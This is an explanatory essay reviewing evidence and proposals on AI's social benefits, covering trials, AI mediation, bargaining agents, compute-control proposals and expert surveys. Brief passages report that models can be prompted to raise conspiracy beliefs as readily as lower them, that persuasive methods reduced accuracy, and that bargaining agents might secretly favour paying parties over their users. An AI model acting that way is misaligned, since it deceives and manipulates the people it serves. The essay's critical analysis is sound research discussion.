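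In September Anthropic said that its Claude model had helped discover a new enzyme system, Reuters reported. Biologists can test whether the enzymes do what Anthropic says, but that wouldn't settle who found them. The New York Times reports in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) that a group in Copenhagen says it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. If so, Claude's contribution should be measured against a discovery that was already well advanced. Claude may have saved the group months or mainly restated what the group knew, and a record of the conversations would help outsiders tell which.

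These two cases need different kinds of checking. A reader can check a mathematical proof without knowing who or what wrote it. The enzymes have to be tested by experiment, and deciding who or what deserves credit for them requires a record of how they were developed. A claim that AI speeds up science also needs some account of the failures, because if a model produces 10,000 bad ideas for every good one, people have a lot of sorting to do.

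### The materials study that MIT disowned

In November 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, then a doctoral student at MIT, released *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*. It described an AI tool that a large American company had supposedly introduced to 1,018 materials scientists in stages, in random order. Scientists with the tool reportedly discovered 44% more materials and filed 39% more patents, and product innovation rose by 17%. It also reported that the best scientists gained the most and that most scientists enjoyed their work less.

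Economists had very little evidence that AI speeds up discovery, and this looked like the ideal study. Newspapers covered it widely, and Acemoglu and his MIT colleague David Autor praised it publicly. Then a computer scientist with experience in materials research questioned how the tool could have worked, and the two economists took the concerns to the university. After an internal review, MIT announced in May 2025 that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data". It asked for the paper to be withdrawn but, citing student privacy, gave no details of what it had found.

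The paper would have done well on the six questions used to identify a serious account, because it named a capability, a mechanism, a baseline and a size, and said who gained and who lost. But those questions test only whether an argument is complete, so a paper based on invented or unreliable data can pass them all. The scientists' reported unhappiness probably made the study more convincing, since advertising rarely includes bad news.

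The warning signs were more ordinary. The company was anonymous, one person controlled the data, and no other researcher had contacted the firm or repeated the analysis. The same caution should apply to a study that finds AI useless, because sceptics may welcome that result. The Kenyan and Swedish trials deserve more trust partly because the researchers registered them in advance and many people from several institutions worked on them.

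### What 768 studies say about well-being

*The impacts of artificial intelligence on environmental sustainability and human well-being* (Luna Carmeno, Domingos and O'Neill, 2026) reviews 768 studies of AI and well-being. Of these, 44% portray AI's effects as positive and 46% as negative, but the balance depends heavily on the subject. O'Neill also led the post-growth critique of AI's economic goals.

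| Subject | What most studies expect |
|---|---|
| Income | 55% positive |
| Health | 51% positive |
| Employment | 48% negative |
| Social cohesion | 51% negative |
| Inequality | 57% negative |

These are percentages of papers, so a philosophical essay counts as much as a trial with 100,000 patients. More than half the studies are purely conceptual, and only 28% are quantitative. Even among the health studies, two-thirds are conceptual. The near-even split therefore mostly reflects what researchers expect, and doesn't show that AI's measured benefits and harms cancel out.

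The reviewers also examined 523 studies of AI and the environment, whose results varied with the question asked. Of the studies of particular applications, such as smarter electricity grids, 92% were positive, compared with 53% of those that looked at wider consequences, including the extra consumption that efficiency can encourage. Researchers usually test a tool on the tasks it was designed to help with, so many favourable trials can coexist with harmful effects that no trial looked for. For instance, AI Consult could make clinicians more careful or slowly weaken their own judgement, and a three-month trial would probably miss the weakening.

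In their review, Luna Carmeno and colleagues found few studies of how AI affects people's thinking or life satisfaction. They describe one comparison across 137 countries in which higher AI adoption was associated with lower current and expected well-being. This is weak evidence that AI lowers well-being, because countries differ in so many other ways. Only 1% of the well-being studies considered the people who label data, mine minerals or live beside data centres. The main searches ended in December 2024, so the review largely misses the trials and more capable models of the following two years.

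### Would better models give better results?

The Kenyan trial used GPT-4o, and the pupils in Nigeria and Turkey used GPT-4. Developers had replaced both models with much better ones by the time the Kenyan results appeared in June 2026. Agweyu and colleagues therefore call their result a benchmark for its time, not a fixed estimate of what AI can do. Whether a better model would have helped more depends on what limited each tool.

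The model used in the Turkish trial gave some wrong answers, and current models make far fewer mistakes in school mathematics. But most of the harm came from students copying answers, and a chatbot that is always right is even more tempting to copy from. Copying could become a bigger problem as AI improves, unless designers build in hints and schools keep some exams free of AI.

In Kenya, treatment failed for about 20 patients in every 1,000. Even perfect advice that every clinician followed could prevent no more than those 20 failures, and some of these patients would have stayed ill even with the best doctor. This limits what a second opinion can achieve in those clinics within 14 days. The trial didn't test whether AI could develop a new malaria vaccine or make a laboratory test cheap enough for every village, so it can't refute Amodei's forecast for medicine. MASAI can't confirm the forecast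 either, because sorting mammograms is a narrow task that software could already do well in 2021, and success at it is little guide to whether AI could plan a programme of cancer research.

A 2026 meta-analysis, *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, found no significant difference in results between ChatGPT-3.5 and ChatGPT-4. It suggests that the tasks rarely needed more than the older model could do. If so, something other than the model may limit learning, but such comparisons easily miss moderate differences, and both models are primitive by current standards.

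Researchers could test the question by repeating a trial in the same place with successive models. Penda could do this because it built AI Consult so that it can swap in another model without redesigning the tool. Detecting a change in patients' outcomes would require an enormous trial, but a few thousand sets of notes were enough to detect a change in errors. If a much stronger model cut treatment errors by 40% instead of 13%, capability was the main limit. If the reduction stayed close to 13%, Penda would do better to spend its money on training, medicines or persuading clinicians to read the alerts.

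## Better collective decisions: proposals and experiments

AI Consult reduced errors in the Kenyan clinics mainly after managers persuaded clinicians to act on its warnings. Many larger problems also persist even though people know what would solve them. Cities have too few homes although builders want to build more, and factories pollute the air their own workers breathe, because the people involved can't agree on terms or don't trust each other to keep them. Some writers therefore think AI's greatest benefit could be helping people bargain, settle disputes and judge evidence. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* concludes that tools for doing this look valuable in nearly every vision it compares.

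### Deals that cost too much to make

The economist Ronald Coase argued that if bargaining were free, a polluter and the neighbours could settle their conflict privately. In practice, they face the transaction costs of finding one another, agreeing on terms and enforcing the result. In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Seb Krier expects AI agents to remove most of these costs. Krier leads frontier policy development at Google DeepMind but wrote the essay in a personal capacity.

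His proposal resembles the personal agents that Parson and colleagues imagined in 2019, but on a much larger scale. Each person's agent learns what that person values and negotiates with millions of others. For example, the agent of a family whose child has asthma announces a price for driving a diesel van down their street. The van's agent compares that price with the cost of a detour, and either pays or goes another way. A neighbour in labour passes without paying. Software holds the payment until it has checked that both sides did what they promised. Obadia (2026) sets out a research programme based on the same premise for ARIA, a British public funder.

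Suppose a builder could save $12,000 by working at night for a month. Ten households live nearby. Nine would accept the noise for $500 each, and the tenth, a nurse who starts work at dawn, would accept it for $3,000. Compensating all ten would cost $7,500, so a deal could make everyone better off, with a total gain of $4,500. But if negotiating and writing an agreement costs $600 per household, bargaining would cost $6,000, more than the deal would gain. If AI agents can do it for $5 per household, $4,450 remains to be shared.

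Who benefits depends on what the law allows before anyone starts to bargain.

| Starting rule | Night work? | Builder | Neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbours have a right to quiet | Yes | Gains at most $4,450 | Get at least full compensation |
| Builder has a right to make noise | Yes | Gains $12,000 | Lose $7,500 |

The work goes ahead either way, because it is worth $12,000 to the builder and the neighbours would pay at most $7,500 to prevent it. Both outcomes are efficient, but most people would call only the first one fair. Krier accepts this and calls the starting rule a constitutional choice. He would begin with existing law and leave changes to democratic politics. He would also settle some matters, such as the character of a neighbourhood, by equal votes instead of money.

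Wealth causes a further problem. If ten richer households on another street would each want $2,000, the builder would have to pay $20,000 there, so the noise goes to the poorer street, and the next noisy project probably will too. Krier replies that poor residents' agents could instantly form a coalition and demand a collective price. That would win them more of the builder's $12,000, but people who need cash will still settle for less than people who don't.

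### Holdouts and hidden information

The builder needs all ten households to agree, so each has a reason to bluff. The nurse could ask for $7,000 instead of $3,000, and the builder would still come out slightly ahead. But if every household asks for $500 more than it needs, the total reaches $12,500 and the deal fails, even though they all wanted it.

Krier suggests a bargaining club in which members privately enter the least they would accept and software turns the entries into a single offer. Everyone receives the same price, so no one gains by exaggerating. This would fail in the example because the nurse would need $3,000, and paying all ten households that much would cost far more than the night work is worth. If the software instead pays each household what it asked for, households again have a reason to exaggerate.

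In 1983 the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that when a buyer and a seller keep their valuations private, and it is uncertain whether a deal is worthwhile, no voluntary bargaining rule finds every good deal without an outside subsidy. Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* concedes that, because of results like this, people will sometimes benefit from misleading even a neutral AI mediator. This incentive remains even if faster computers make it easier to communicate.

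Krier's second remedy is to tax people on the price they claim. At 1% a year, someone who says she would accept a new building next door only for $10 million pays $100,000 a year. This deters bluffing, but it also charges people who are telling the truth. The nurse would pay six times as much as her neighbours because she needs quiet more than they do. Krier would also make any coalition that blocks a project reimburse the people who lose out, such as tenants who face higher rents. That may be good policy, but if homeowners have to pay to refuse a project, they have lost much of the right they were supposed to be selling.

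Some transaction costs are also useful. One reader commented under the essay that AI has made tailored job applications effortless, so employers can learn less from an application about how much the candidate wants the job. Similarly, a council now hears only from residents who care enough to write. If AI agents wrote for residents, it might receive far more complaints about minor problems such as barking dogs.

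### If everyone could be a thousand times richer

People bargain only if they expect to do better by bargaining than by using force. In *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, Eric Drexler (2018), an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, argued that the prospect of enormous abundance could make cooperation the safer choice. He named this future after Vilfredo Pareto, who counted a change as an improvement if somebody gains and nobody loses. A later essay with the same title explains the reasoning using logarithmic utility, in which each doubling of resources adds the same amount of utility.

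Suppose two countries each hold half of the world's resources. As the total grows, they can keep sharing it equally, or one can try to take 90%. If the attempt fails, the conflict destroys all the new resources and the aggressor keeps only what it has today. The gains in the table are natural logarithms of how many times richer the country becomes.

| Growth in total resources | Gain from an equal split | Gain from taking 90% | Highest risk of failure worth taking |
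|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 0.41 | 0.99 | 59% |
| 1,000 times | 6.91 | 7.50 | 8% |

Taking 90% adds 0.59 in both rows, so the reward for greed is unchanged, but the aggressor stands to lose more. Drexler adds that most people would care more about doubling their present income than about doubling a vast windfall, which would lower the acceptable risk further.

The essay acknowledges that the argument requires leaders to see the whole expansion as one decision. A 1,000-fold increase equals about 17 successive increases of 50%, and a leader who looks only one step ahead faces the choice in the first row each time. Even with explosive growth of 30% a year, the full expansion would take 26 years. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* warns of a "last scramble" for position before the abundance arrives. A country with a big lead in AI might also estimate its risk of failure at below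 8%.

The desire for status is even harder to accommodate. For a ruler who cares about his share of the total, half of a huge economy is no better than half of a small one. Drexler suggests that abundance eases rivalry over wealth, since everyone can have a high standard of living despite large gaps in wealth, but he concedes that the wish for power over others "remains problematic".

### Making attack harder

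Better defences would raise aggressors' risk of failure, whatever their goals. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the blockchain platform Ethereum, argues in *d/acc* (2025) for speeding up technologies that protect people without handing more power to a central authority. He thinks that where attack is easy, people end up in constant conflict or under a permanent protector. He doesn't trust central bodies to manage dangers alone, and cites the World Health Organization's long delay in acknowledging that Covid spreads through the air.

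Buterin imagines a pandemic in 2042. A software update lets pocket air testers detect the new virus, and instructions for making a vaccine are due within weeks. Filters in most buildings have already slowed transmission, and about 60% of people wear a mask or stay home when a tester tells them to. These measures are enough to end the outbreak without compulsion. For example, if filters cut the number of people each patient infects from 5 to 2, and the other precautions prevent 60% of the remaining infections, each patient infects only 0.8 others and the disease dies out.

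Buterin takes especially seriously the objection that if superintelligence could arrive within about six years, there may be no time to build these defences, so someone must also slow down the dangerous technology. His first answer is legal liability, perhaps even for the owners of equipment that an AI hacks into, which would give them a reason to secure it. If that isn't enough, he would want the ability to cut the world's computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two. Industrial AI chips would run only with weekly signatures from three international bodies, which could approve either every chip or none.

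That rule prevents the signatories from singling out one company or country. But three organisations would still be able to shut down most of the world's AI, which fits poorly with a philosophy of decentralisation. It can also be hard to tell in advance whether a tool will serve defence or attack. Software that finds security holes can help either a hospital or a blackmailer, depending on who runs it first.

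### Tools for evidence and agreement

*Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026), from the research group Forethought, describes 19 possible tools for reasoning and coordination. Some would check claims, for instance by tracing a statistic to its source or showing how often a speaker has been right about a subject. Others would help one person decide, by forecasting the results of a choice or warning her before she does something she may regret. Forethought's *AI tools for collective epistemics* suggests that honesty might become an advantage if everyone could easily check who is trustworthy. This seems likely when investors are choosing an analyst, but less likely when voters enjoy hearing their own side.

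The tools proposed for groups are more ambitious. An AI facilitator would interview between 3 and 300 people in private, map their disagreements and revise a proposal until most of them could accept it. An AI auditor would read one organisation's confidential files, answer questions that the organisation and a rival had agreed on, and then delete the data. AI developers could perhaps use such an auditor to confirm that a competitor was keeping a promise to slow down. A similar tool could compare a public body's internal records with its public statements. Forethought's example is the British Post Office, whose faulty Horizon computer system led to hundreds of wrongful prosecutions.

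Forethought acknowledges that nobody can yet provide the security that high-stakes negotiations need, or prove that an AI judge is neutral. The tools could also help companies fix prices or a small group plan a coup. The researchers expect the benefits of some versions to outweigh these harms, but consider this an open question. Confidentiality is the hardest part to get right, because a system that helps rival states trust each other without revealing their secrets could also help conspirators do so.

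### The Habermas Machine

Researchers have tested a simple form of AI facilitation. Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine takes its name from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that people who reason together under ideal conditions will reach agreement. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, report experiments with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. A typical group of five went through these steps:

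1. Each person privately wrote a paragraph on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafted many possible group statements.
3. A second model predicted how each person would rank the drafts.
4. The system treated these predictions as votes in a ranked-choice election and showed the group the leading drafts, which people then ranked themselves.
5. People criticised the winner, and the system drafted new statements that took their criticisms into account.

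To compare the machine with people, the researchers trained one participant in each of 75 groups to act as mediator and promised them a bonus. The other members preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. This is a modest lead over amateurs, and it gives little evidence of how the machine would compare with professional mediators. Outside judges found the machine's statements clearer, but no better at summarising the opinions fairly or including the minority view.

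The researchers also measured agreement as the gap between the shares of a group on each side of a question. If four people out of five agree and one disagrees, the gap is 60 points. The gap grew by about eight points on average. One person changing sides in a group of five moves it by 40 points, so the average increase equals one such change in every five groups. Agreement did not grow in groups that only read one another's opinions. In an exploratory analysis, it did grow where the human mediator's statement had won, so the benefit may come from mediation in general. The machine's main advantage would then be that it works in seconds instead of minutes and without fatigue.

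Minorities made up 29% of a divided group on average, and the researchers estimated that minority views had a weight of 29% in the first statements and 36% in the revised ones. Opinions still moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority.

Finally, 200 people representative of the British population discussed nine questions over three weekly sessions. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, while views on Brexit didn't change. Unlike a real citizens' assembly, this one didn't hear from experts, and the machine doesn't check facts, so a group could agree on something false. The researchers asked for people's views right after the sessions, so the results don't show whether the agreement lasted.

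In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) consider much larger groups. They suggest dividing 1,000 residents into 100 tables of ten, finding a statement for each table, and then merging the statements in two further rounds. A view held by 10% of residents would have about one supporter at each table. If the first statements leave it out, the later rounds will never consider it, although it has 100 supporters. The researchers want residents to be able to inspect the statements at every level, which would reveal the omission but not prevent it.

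Other critics question whether agreement is the right goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises Volpe's argument that Habermas himself did not want discussion organised around reaching consensus. *Computation and Deliberation*, in Communications of the ACM, calls for AI that strengthens the human relationships in a debate, whereas users of the Habermas Machine never speak to one another. In an earlier trial, reported in *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse* (2023), Argyle, Bail and colleagues gave one person in a heated online conversation an assistant that suggested better ways to phrase messages. The partner rated the conversation more highly, and both people became more willing to let opponents express their views. Neither changed position on the issue, but better conversation may be a more realistic aim than agreement in a divided society.

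*Habermolt* (2026) identifies people's attention as the remaining limit, because participants still have to read, write and come back. It proposes AI representatives that deliberate for them. That would save time but could lose part of the benefit. People in the British experiments shifted their views after reading a statement that took account of others' opinions, and citizens whose agents do the reading wouldn't have that chance to reconsider.

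### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

For *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (*Science*, 2024), Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and why they believed it. Participants then exchanged three rounds of messages with GPT-4 Turbo, which either argued against the theory, using evidence that answered the person's own reasons, or chatted about something unrelated. The arguments reduced belief by about a fifth on average, and the effect was still there two months later. A person who started at 80 on a 100-point scale would drop to 64 with a reduction of that size, so most participants became less sure without giving up the belief.

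This surprised many psychologists, who had thought that such beliefs met emotional needs and so couldn't be changed with facts. Follow-up experiments in 2025 supported the simpler explanation that facts had changed people's minds. The conversations worked about as well when people thought they were talking to a human expert, but stopped working when the researchers told the model to persuade without facts or evidence.

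In a 2026 preprint, Costello and a different group of colleagues told GPT-4o to argue either for or against a conspiracy theory that participants were unsure about. The model raised belief about as effectively as it lowered it. A corrective conversation reversed the increase in belief. Telling the model to use only accurate information made it much worse at promoting conspiracy theories, but this safeguard depends on whoever runs the model giving that instruction.

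Work on political persuasion is less reassuring. In 2025 Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues reported experiments with almost 77,000 people in Britain, in which the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. Their 2026 preprint, *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI could be more persuasive than professional persuaders. A real campaign would probably have a smaller effect, because participants in such studies have agreed to read the messages, while most people ignore most political messages. This limit may apply less to a personal agent, since an owner who consults it every day is already attentive to what it says.

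### From the laboratory to society

In the experiments, researchers chose the goal and had no stake in which side won. Outside the laboratory, according to *The Coasean Singularity?*, firms will design the agents and make money from them. Krier expects competition to keep the agents working in users' interests, because users will leave a provider that serves them badly. That works only if users can tell when they are being served badly. A nurse whose agent accepts $3,100 for a month of noise never learns that the builder would have paid $6,000. She might need independent auditors to test her agent against others in simulated bargains, and rules against providers secretly favouring builders who pay them more.

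People who can afford better agents may have an advantage in negotiations. If the builder's agent can think a thousand times longer, it may find the weak point in the nurse's position even though her agent is excellent by today's standards. Krier compares agents to phones, and points out that a billionaire's phone is no better than anyone else's, but phones don't compete with each other the way negotiating agents do. Krier's publicly funded vouchers would guarantee everyone an agent, but not an equally capable one. Forethought also expects wealthy actors to benefit first by default, because some of these tools will need a lot of computing power.

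Consent can also become less meaningful. In another of Krier's examples, a health insurer offers a discount to customers whose agents report their eating habits and steer them away from sugar. The healthiest eaters accept first. The insurer can then assume that everyone who refuses is a worse risk and charge them more, until people who only wanted privacy have to pay much higher premiums.

Some actors will refuse to bargain at all. A politician who wins votes by keeping a grievance alive loses them if an AI mediator settles it, and a militia leader may have no standing in a country at peace. In principle, those who gain from a settlement could pay them to accept it. But as Acemoglu has argued, people with political power can't credibly promise how they will use it later, because nobody can force them to keep the promise. A ruler who gives up power in return for a pension has to trust the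 new government to pay it. Krier hopes that public records of every deal would deter such betrayals. Records can embarrass a government that depends on voters or lenders, but they can't force a dictator to pay. Krier leaves terrorists and other violent actors to the state, since no payment would stop them.

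## Surveys, forecasts and written scenarios

Krier and Forethought describe what AI could do for society if their ideas worked. Researchers have surveyed experts and the public to learn what is likely to happen. Other writers have described a possible future in detail, sometimes year by year.

### What AI researchers expect

Since 2016, the research project AI Impacts has run four surveys of researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. They focus on high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. Respondents assume that HLMI will exist one day and divide 100% probability among five possible long-run effects on humanity. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) gives the median answers from the first survey.

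| Long-run effect on humanity | Median probability |
|---|---|
| Extremely good | 20% |
| On balance good | 25% |
| Neutral | 20% |
| On balance bad | 10% |
| Extremely bad, such as human extinction | 5% |

The figures add up to only 80% because each row is a separate median, so they don't describe any one person's view. In the third survey, from 2023, 68.3% of respondents thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, according to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). But 48% of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance to something as bad as extinction, and 59% of the pessimists gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good outcome. The headlines left out the optimistic majority. They were all variations on a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*.

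The questionnaire's example of an extremely good outcome is rapid growth in human flourishing. Respondents who hoped for cures and those who hoped for a shorter working week could therefore give the same answer, without explaining how either would come about.

AI Impacts published the fourth survey, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, in September 2026, although the researchers had answered it in December 2024. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), they gave HLMI an even chance of existing by 2042. That date was 2061 in the first survey and 2047 in the third. The median estimate of the chance of extinction, or of a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power, rose from 5% to 10% in a year. When AI Impacts asked which pace of development over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 34% chose a faster one, 34% a slower one and 29%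 the current one.

### How far to trust the answers

AI Impacts has asked survey respondents when to expect high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people, and when machines could take over every occupation. In one survey, the dates were 2042 and 2098. They should be close, since machines that could do every task could presumably do every job. In the 2023 survey they were even further apart, by about 69 years, as *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI Impacts Survey*, objects to other answers, such as a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than people two years after HLMI. He thinks it would be vastly better from the first day. That may go too far, since a machine could start out only slightly better at everything, but few respondents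 seem to have a consistent picture of the future.

Giving people a list of possible answers also affects what they say. Portfolio describes another survey in which more than 4,000 AI researchers could name any concern, and only 3% put existential risk first. People can think a disaster fairly likely and still not mention it unprompted, and the same is probably true of great benefits.

Only 10% of the researchers AI Impacts invited to the latest survey replied. About half of respondents gave extinction or a similar disaster at least a 10% chance. If only 30% of the people who didn't reply would have said the same, the share among everyone invited would be about a third. As AI Impacts explains in its answers to critics, the 2023 response rate of 15% was normal or high for a survey of this kind. AI Impacts also tries to prevent nonresponse bias by paying respondents, sending reminders and not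 revealing the topic in the invitation. These are good precautions, but the views of the other 90% are still unknown. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented too, because those companies now publish less at the conferences from which AI Impacts draws its sample.

The answers also predate the much stronger models of 2025 and 2026. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports an October 2026 poll in which 48.5% of researchers expected AI's long-run effect to be good and 29.1% expected it to be bad. The poll had only 103 respondents, so chance alone could move the first figure by about ten points either way.

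The surveys are better evidence of how much informed people disagree, and of how their views change, than of what effects HLMI will have. HLMI has never existed, so no respondent has a record of predicting its effects, and knowing how to train a neural network doesn't make someone an expert on hospitals or wages. The shift from 2061 to 2042, for example, is meaningful evidence of changing views because AI Impacts has kept its questions almost identical.

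### Forecasts with deadlines

The Forecasting Research Institute asks about nearer events whose outcomes it can check. It compares forecasts from experts, the public and superforecasters (people with unusually good records in forecasting contests). The median expert on its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel expects that by 2040 AI will have had effects comparable to those of a "technology of the century".

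The experts disagree most about the benefits. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports that the most optimistic quarter of the panel expect AI-discovered drugs to bring in 50% of the sales of newly approved American drugs in 2040, while the least optimistic quarter expect 10%. Human trials take six to ten years, so most of those drugs would have to enter trials by the early 2030s. Observers could therefore tell well before 2040 which group was closer. The measure is imperfect because people already disagree about whether AI discovered the psoriasis pill zasocitinib, and because sales depend on prices as well as on how much the drugs improve health.

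Such forecasts are easy to misread. The panel predicted what share of its own members would choose "rapid" as the best description of AI progress by 2030, and the average answer was 23%. Wladawsky-Berger reports this as the average expert seeing a 23% chance of very rapid progress. But an expert certain that progress would be slow could still expect 23% of colleagues to choose "rapid". According to comments under *Introducing LEAP*, the Institute corrected its report after a critic pointed this out.

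In June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* put the median date for AGI at 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, if it arrives this century. The Institute's definition requires AI to beat the top tenth of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. HLMI also includes physical tasks, which should make it harder to achieve, yet the AI Impacts respondents expected it eight years sooner than these experts expect AGI.

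The panel's short-term and long-term forecasts are also hard to reconcile. METR, a research organisation, tracks the longest software tasks that AI can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened in April 2026. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours by the end of the year, which means doubling about every seven months. At that pace AI would reach eight hours in the second half of 2027, but the same experts predicted 2030. The public's year-end forecast of three hours implies reaching eight hours in late 2027, but they predicted 2037. Either people expect a sharp slowdown soon, or they find it hard to imagine how much steady doubling adds up to.

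Past forecasts have both underestimated and overestimated AI progress. In a tournament the Institute held in 2022, experts put the chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at about 9%, and superforecasters put it at about 2%. Two companies' systems reached that standard in July 2025. But in 2016, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. In the Swedish screening trial, which began five years later, a radiologist still read every scan.

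Expecting AGI soon doesn't seem to make someone better or worse at short-term forecasting. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* finds that people who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 predicted 2025 benchmark results about as well as people who expected it later. One reason is that forecasters can agree about test scores but disagree about how much those scores matter outside the test.

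### What the public hopes for

The American public is much less hopeful about AI than experts are. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, which Portfolio cites, 56% of AI experts but only 17% of US adults expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years. The public may doubt the technology itself or that its gains will reach them. Both doubts are reasonable, but improving the technology would address only the first.

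CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports a September 2026 poll of 2,051 American adults. They were optimistic about scientific advances, especially in medicine, but worried about jobs and pessimistic overall. Most wanted developers to slow down but not stop, which is consistent with wanting the cures while distrusting the people in charge of the transition.

Anthropic surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans in 2026. In a simple random sample, that many respondents would give a margin of error of 0.4 percentage points, compared with 2.2 for about 2,000 respondents. But a larger sample doesn't remove the sponsor's interest in the results. Anthropic sells AI, lobbies governments about its regulation, and chose the survey's questions and their wording. Differences in wording may explain part of the 56-year gap in the AI Impacts results, so Anthropic's questionnaire is worth reading before its percentages.

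Anthropic had Claude interview about 81,000 of its users about their hopes for AI. The largest group, nearly a fifth, mainly wanted to do better work, while only about a tenth put large social aims such as curing disease first. The participants had already chosen to use Claude, and some may have softened their answers out of politeness to the AI interviewing them. Still, their modest hopes are a useful contrast to the essays of company founders. Cutting an hour of paperwork a day, for example, doesn't require superintelligence, and researchers can test within months whether AI achieves this.

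### Futures with a timeline

Writing a scenario requires fitting together answers that a survey would collect separately. In 2022 the Future of Life Institute held a worldbuilding contest for hopeful accounts of the year 2045, set at least five years after AGI was developed. Entrants had to submit a year-by-year timeline, answers to a set of questions about their world, two short stories about a day in it, and a piece of art or other media.

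A timeline makes it hard to skip steps. An entrant who wants a cure for Alzheimer's in every clinic by 2040 has to say when the large trials began and who paid for the drug. The stories test whether entrants have thought about daily life, because a character needs a home, an income and something to do all day. But entrants could take the hardest part for granted, since the rules required them to assume that there had been no major war or other global catastrophe and that the great powers had kept a stable, if uneasy, balance. The contest could therefore produce attractive futures but little evidence that they would come about.

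The Foresight Institute, a non-profit that promotes research on emerging technologies, questioned another common assumption, the race to AGI, in two pathways to 2035. In one, developers concentrate on powerful tools that people control, instead of autonomous agents. The other follows Buterin's idea of decentralised, defensive technology. If a benefit such as better drug design appears in both pathways, it probably doesn't depend on AGI.

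Readers can find a weak step even in a single writer's sketch if it includes numbers. With the numbers used earlier, Buterin's pandemic of 2042 dies out because people's precautions prevent 60% of the infections that filters don't. If precautions prevented only 40%, each patient would infect 1.2 others and the outbreak would grow. The good outcome therefore depends at least as much on how people respond to an alarm as on the air tester.

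### Eighteen milestones

In *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (2024), Cuéllar, Dean and colleagues start from present problems instead of a distant year. The group, which includes the computer scientist David Patterson, interviewed two dozen experts, among them Barack Obama and the Nobel laureate John Jumper. They propose 18 research milestones, supported by prizes and research centres. They want AI aides that take over teachers' grading and record-keeping, make scientists more productive, and help nurses and physician assistants treat more patients where doctors are scarce. One proposed prize is for teaching workers new skills quickly.

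Their advice on jobs depends on how customers respond to lower prices. If workers become *p* times as productive, prices fall in proportion, and demand has a price elasticity of *ε*, then employment is multiplied by

*p^(ε−1).*

When productivity doubles, employment rises by 41% if the elasticity of demand (*ε*) is 1.5 and falls by 29% if it is 0.5. Cuéllar and colleagues therefore recommend directing AI toward fields where demand is elastic. They note that the United States had 11 times as many programmers in 2020 as in 1970, despite enormous gains in productivity, while the number of farm jobs fell by three quarters between 1940 and 2020.

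Programming also grew because computers spread into every industry, so price explains only part of the elevenfold increase. The argument also works only while extra output needs extra people. If AI could do all of a programmer's job, more demand for software would mean more chips instead of more programmers. The group deliberately leave AGI out of their analysis, which makes their targets easier to check but less useful as a guide to a world with advanced AI.

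Cuéllar and colleagues also want randomised trials before AI is widely used in high-stakes fields, and monitoring afterwards. The Kenyan clinics have since run a randomised trial of a tool much like their proposed healthcare aide, and found better decisions but no clear improvement in patients' recovery. Few other optimistic proposals have been tested so directly. They are also modest about their own foresight, and quote a verdict that experts of all kinds have "an almost unblemished record of incorrectly forecasting" what new technologies do in the long run.

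### Why detail persuades and repels

Detail makes a scenario easier to criticise, but also makes it seem more likely than it is. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations the next year. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two powers would then break off relations. The second group's estimate was more than three times as high. It should have been lower, because the first group's question covered a break in relations for any reason, including an invasion of Poland.

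AI researchers may also rate a specific event as more likely than a general one that includes it. In *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, Grace (2022) reports a median of 5% for the chance that AI causes human extinction or something similar. A different random group gave 10% for the chance that this happens because people can't control AI. Grace notes that the difference could be noise. But naming a cause helps people picture an event, which can make it seem more likely. A hopeful story that includes a named scientist and a date for a cure probably has the same effect.

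A scenario with ten independent steps, each 90% likely, has about a 35% chance of happening as written. The good outcome it describes could still happen in some other way, so a writer should mark which steps that outcome needs and which only make the story vivid.

Readers often dislike detailed utopias even when they find them believable. In *Why Describing Utopia Goes Badly* (2021), Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argues that such descriptions tend to sound dull because the writer has removed the conflict and danger that make stories interesting. They also tend to sound homogeneous, because a writer can describe only a few ways of life, and a reader who wouldn't choose any of them feels trapped, even if the society would allow thousands more. Finally, they tend to sound alien, because people are attached to the familiar, so a large change in family life or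 work seems like a loss before anyone has tried it.

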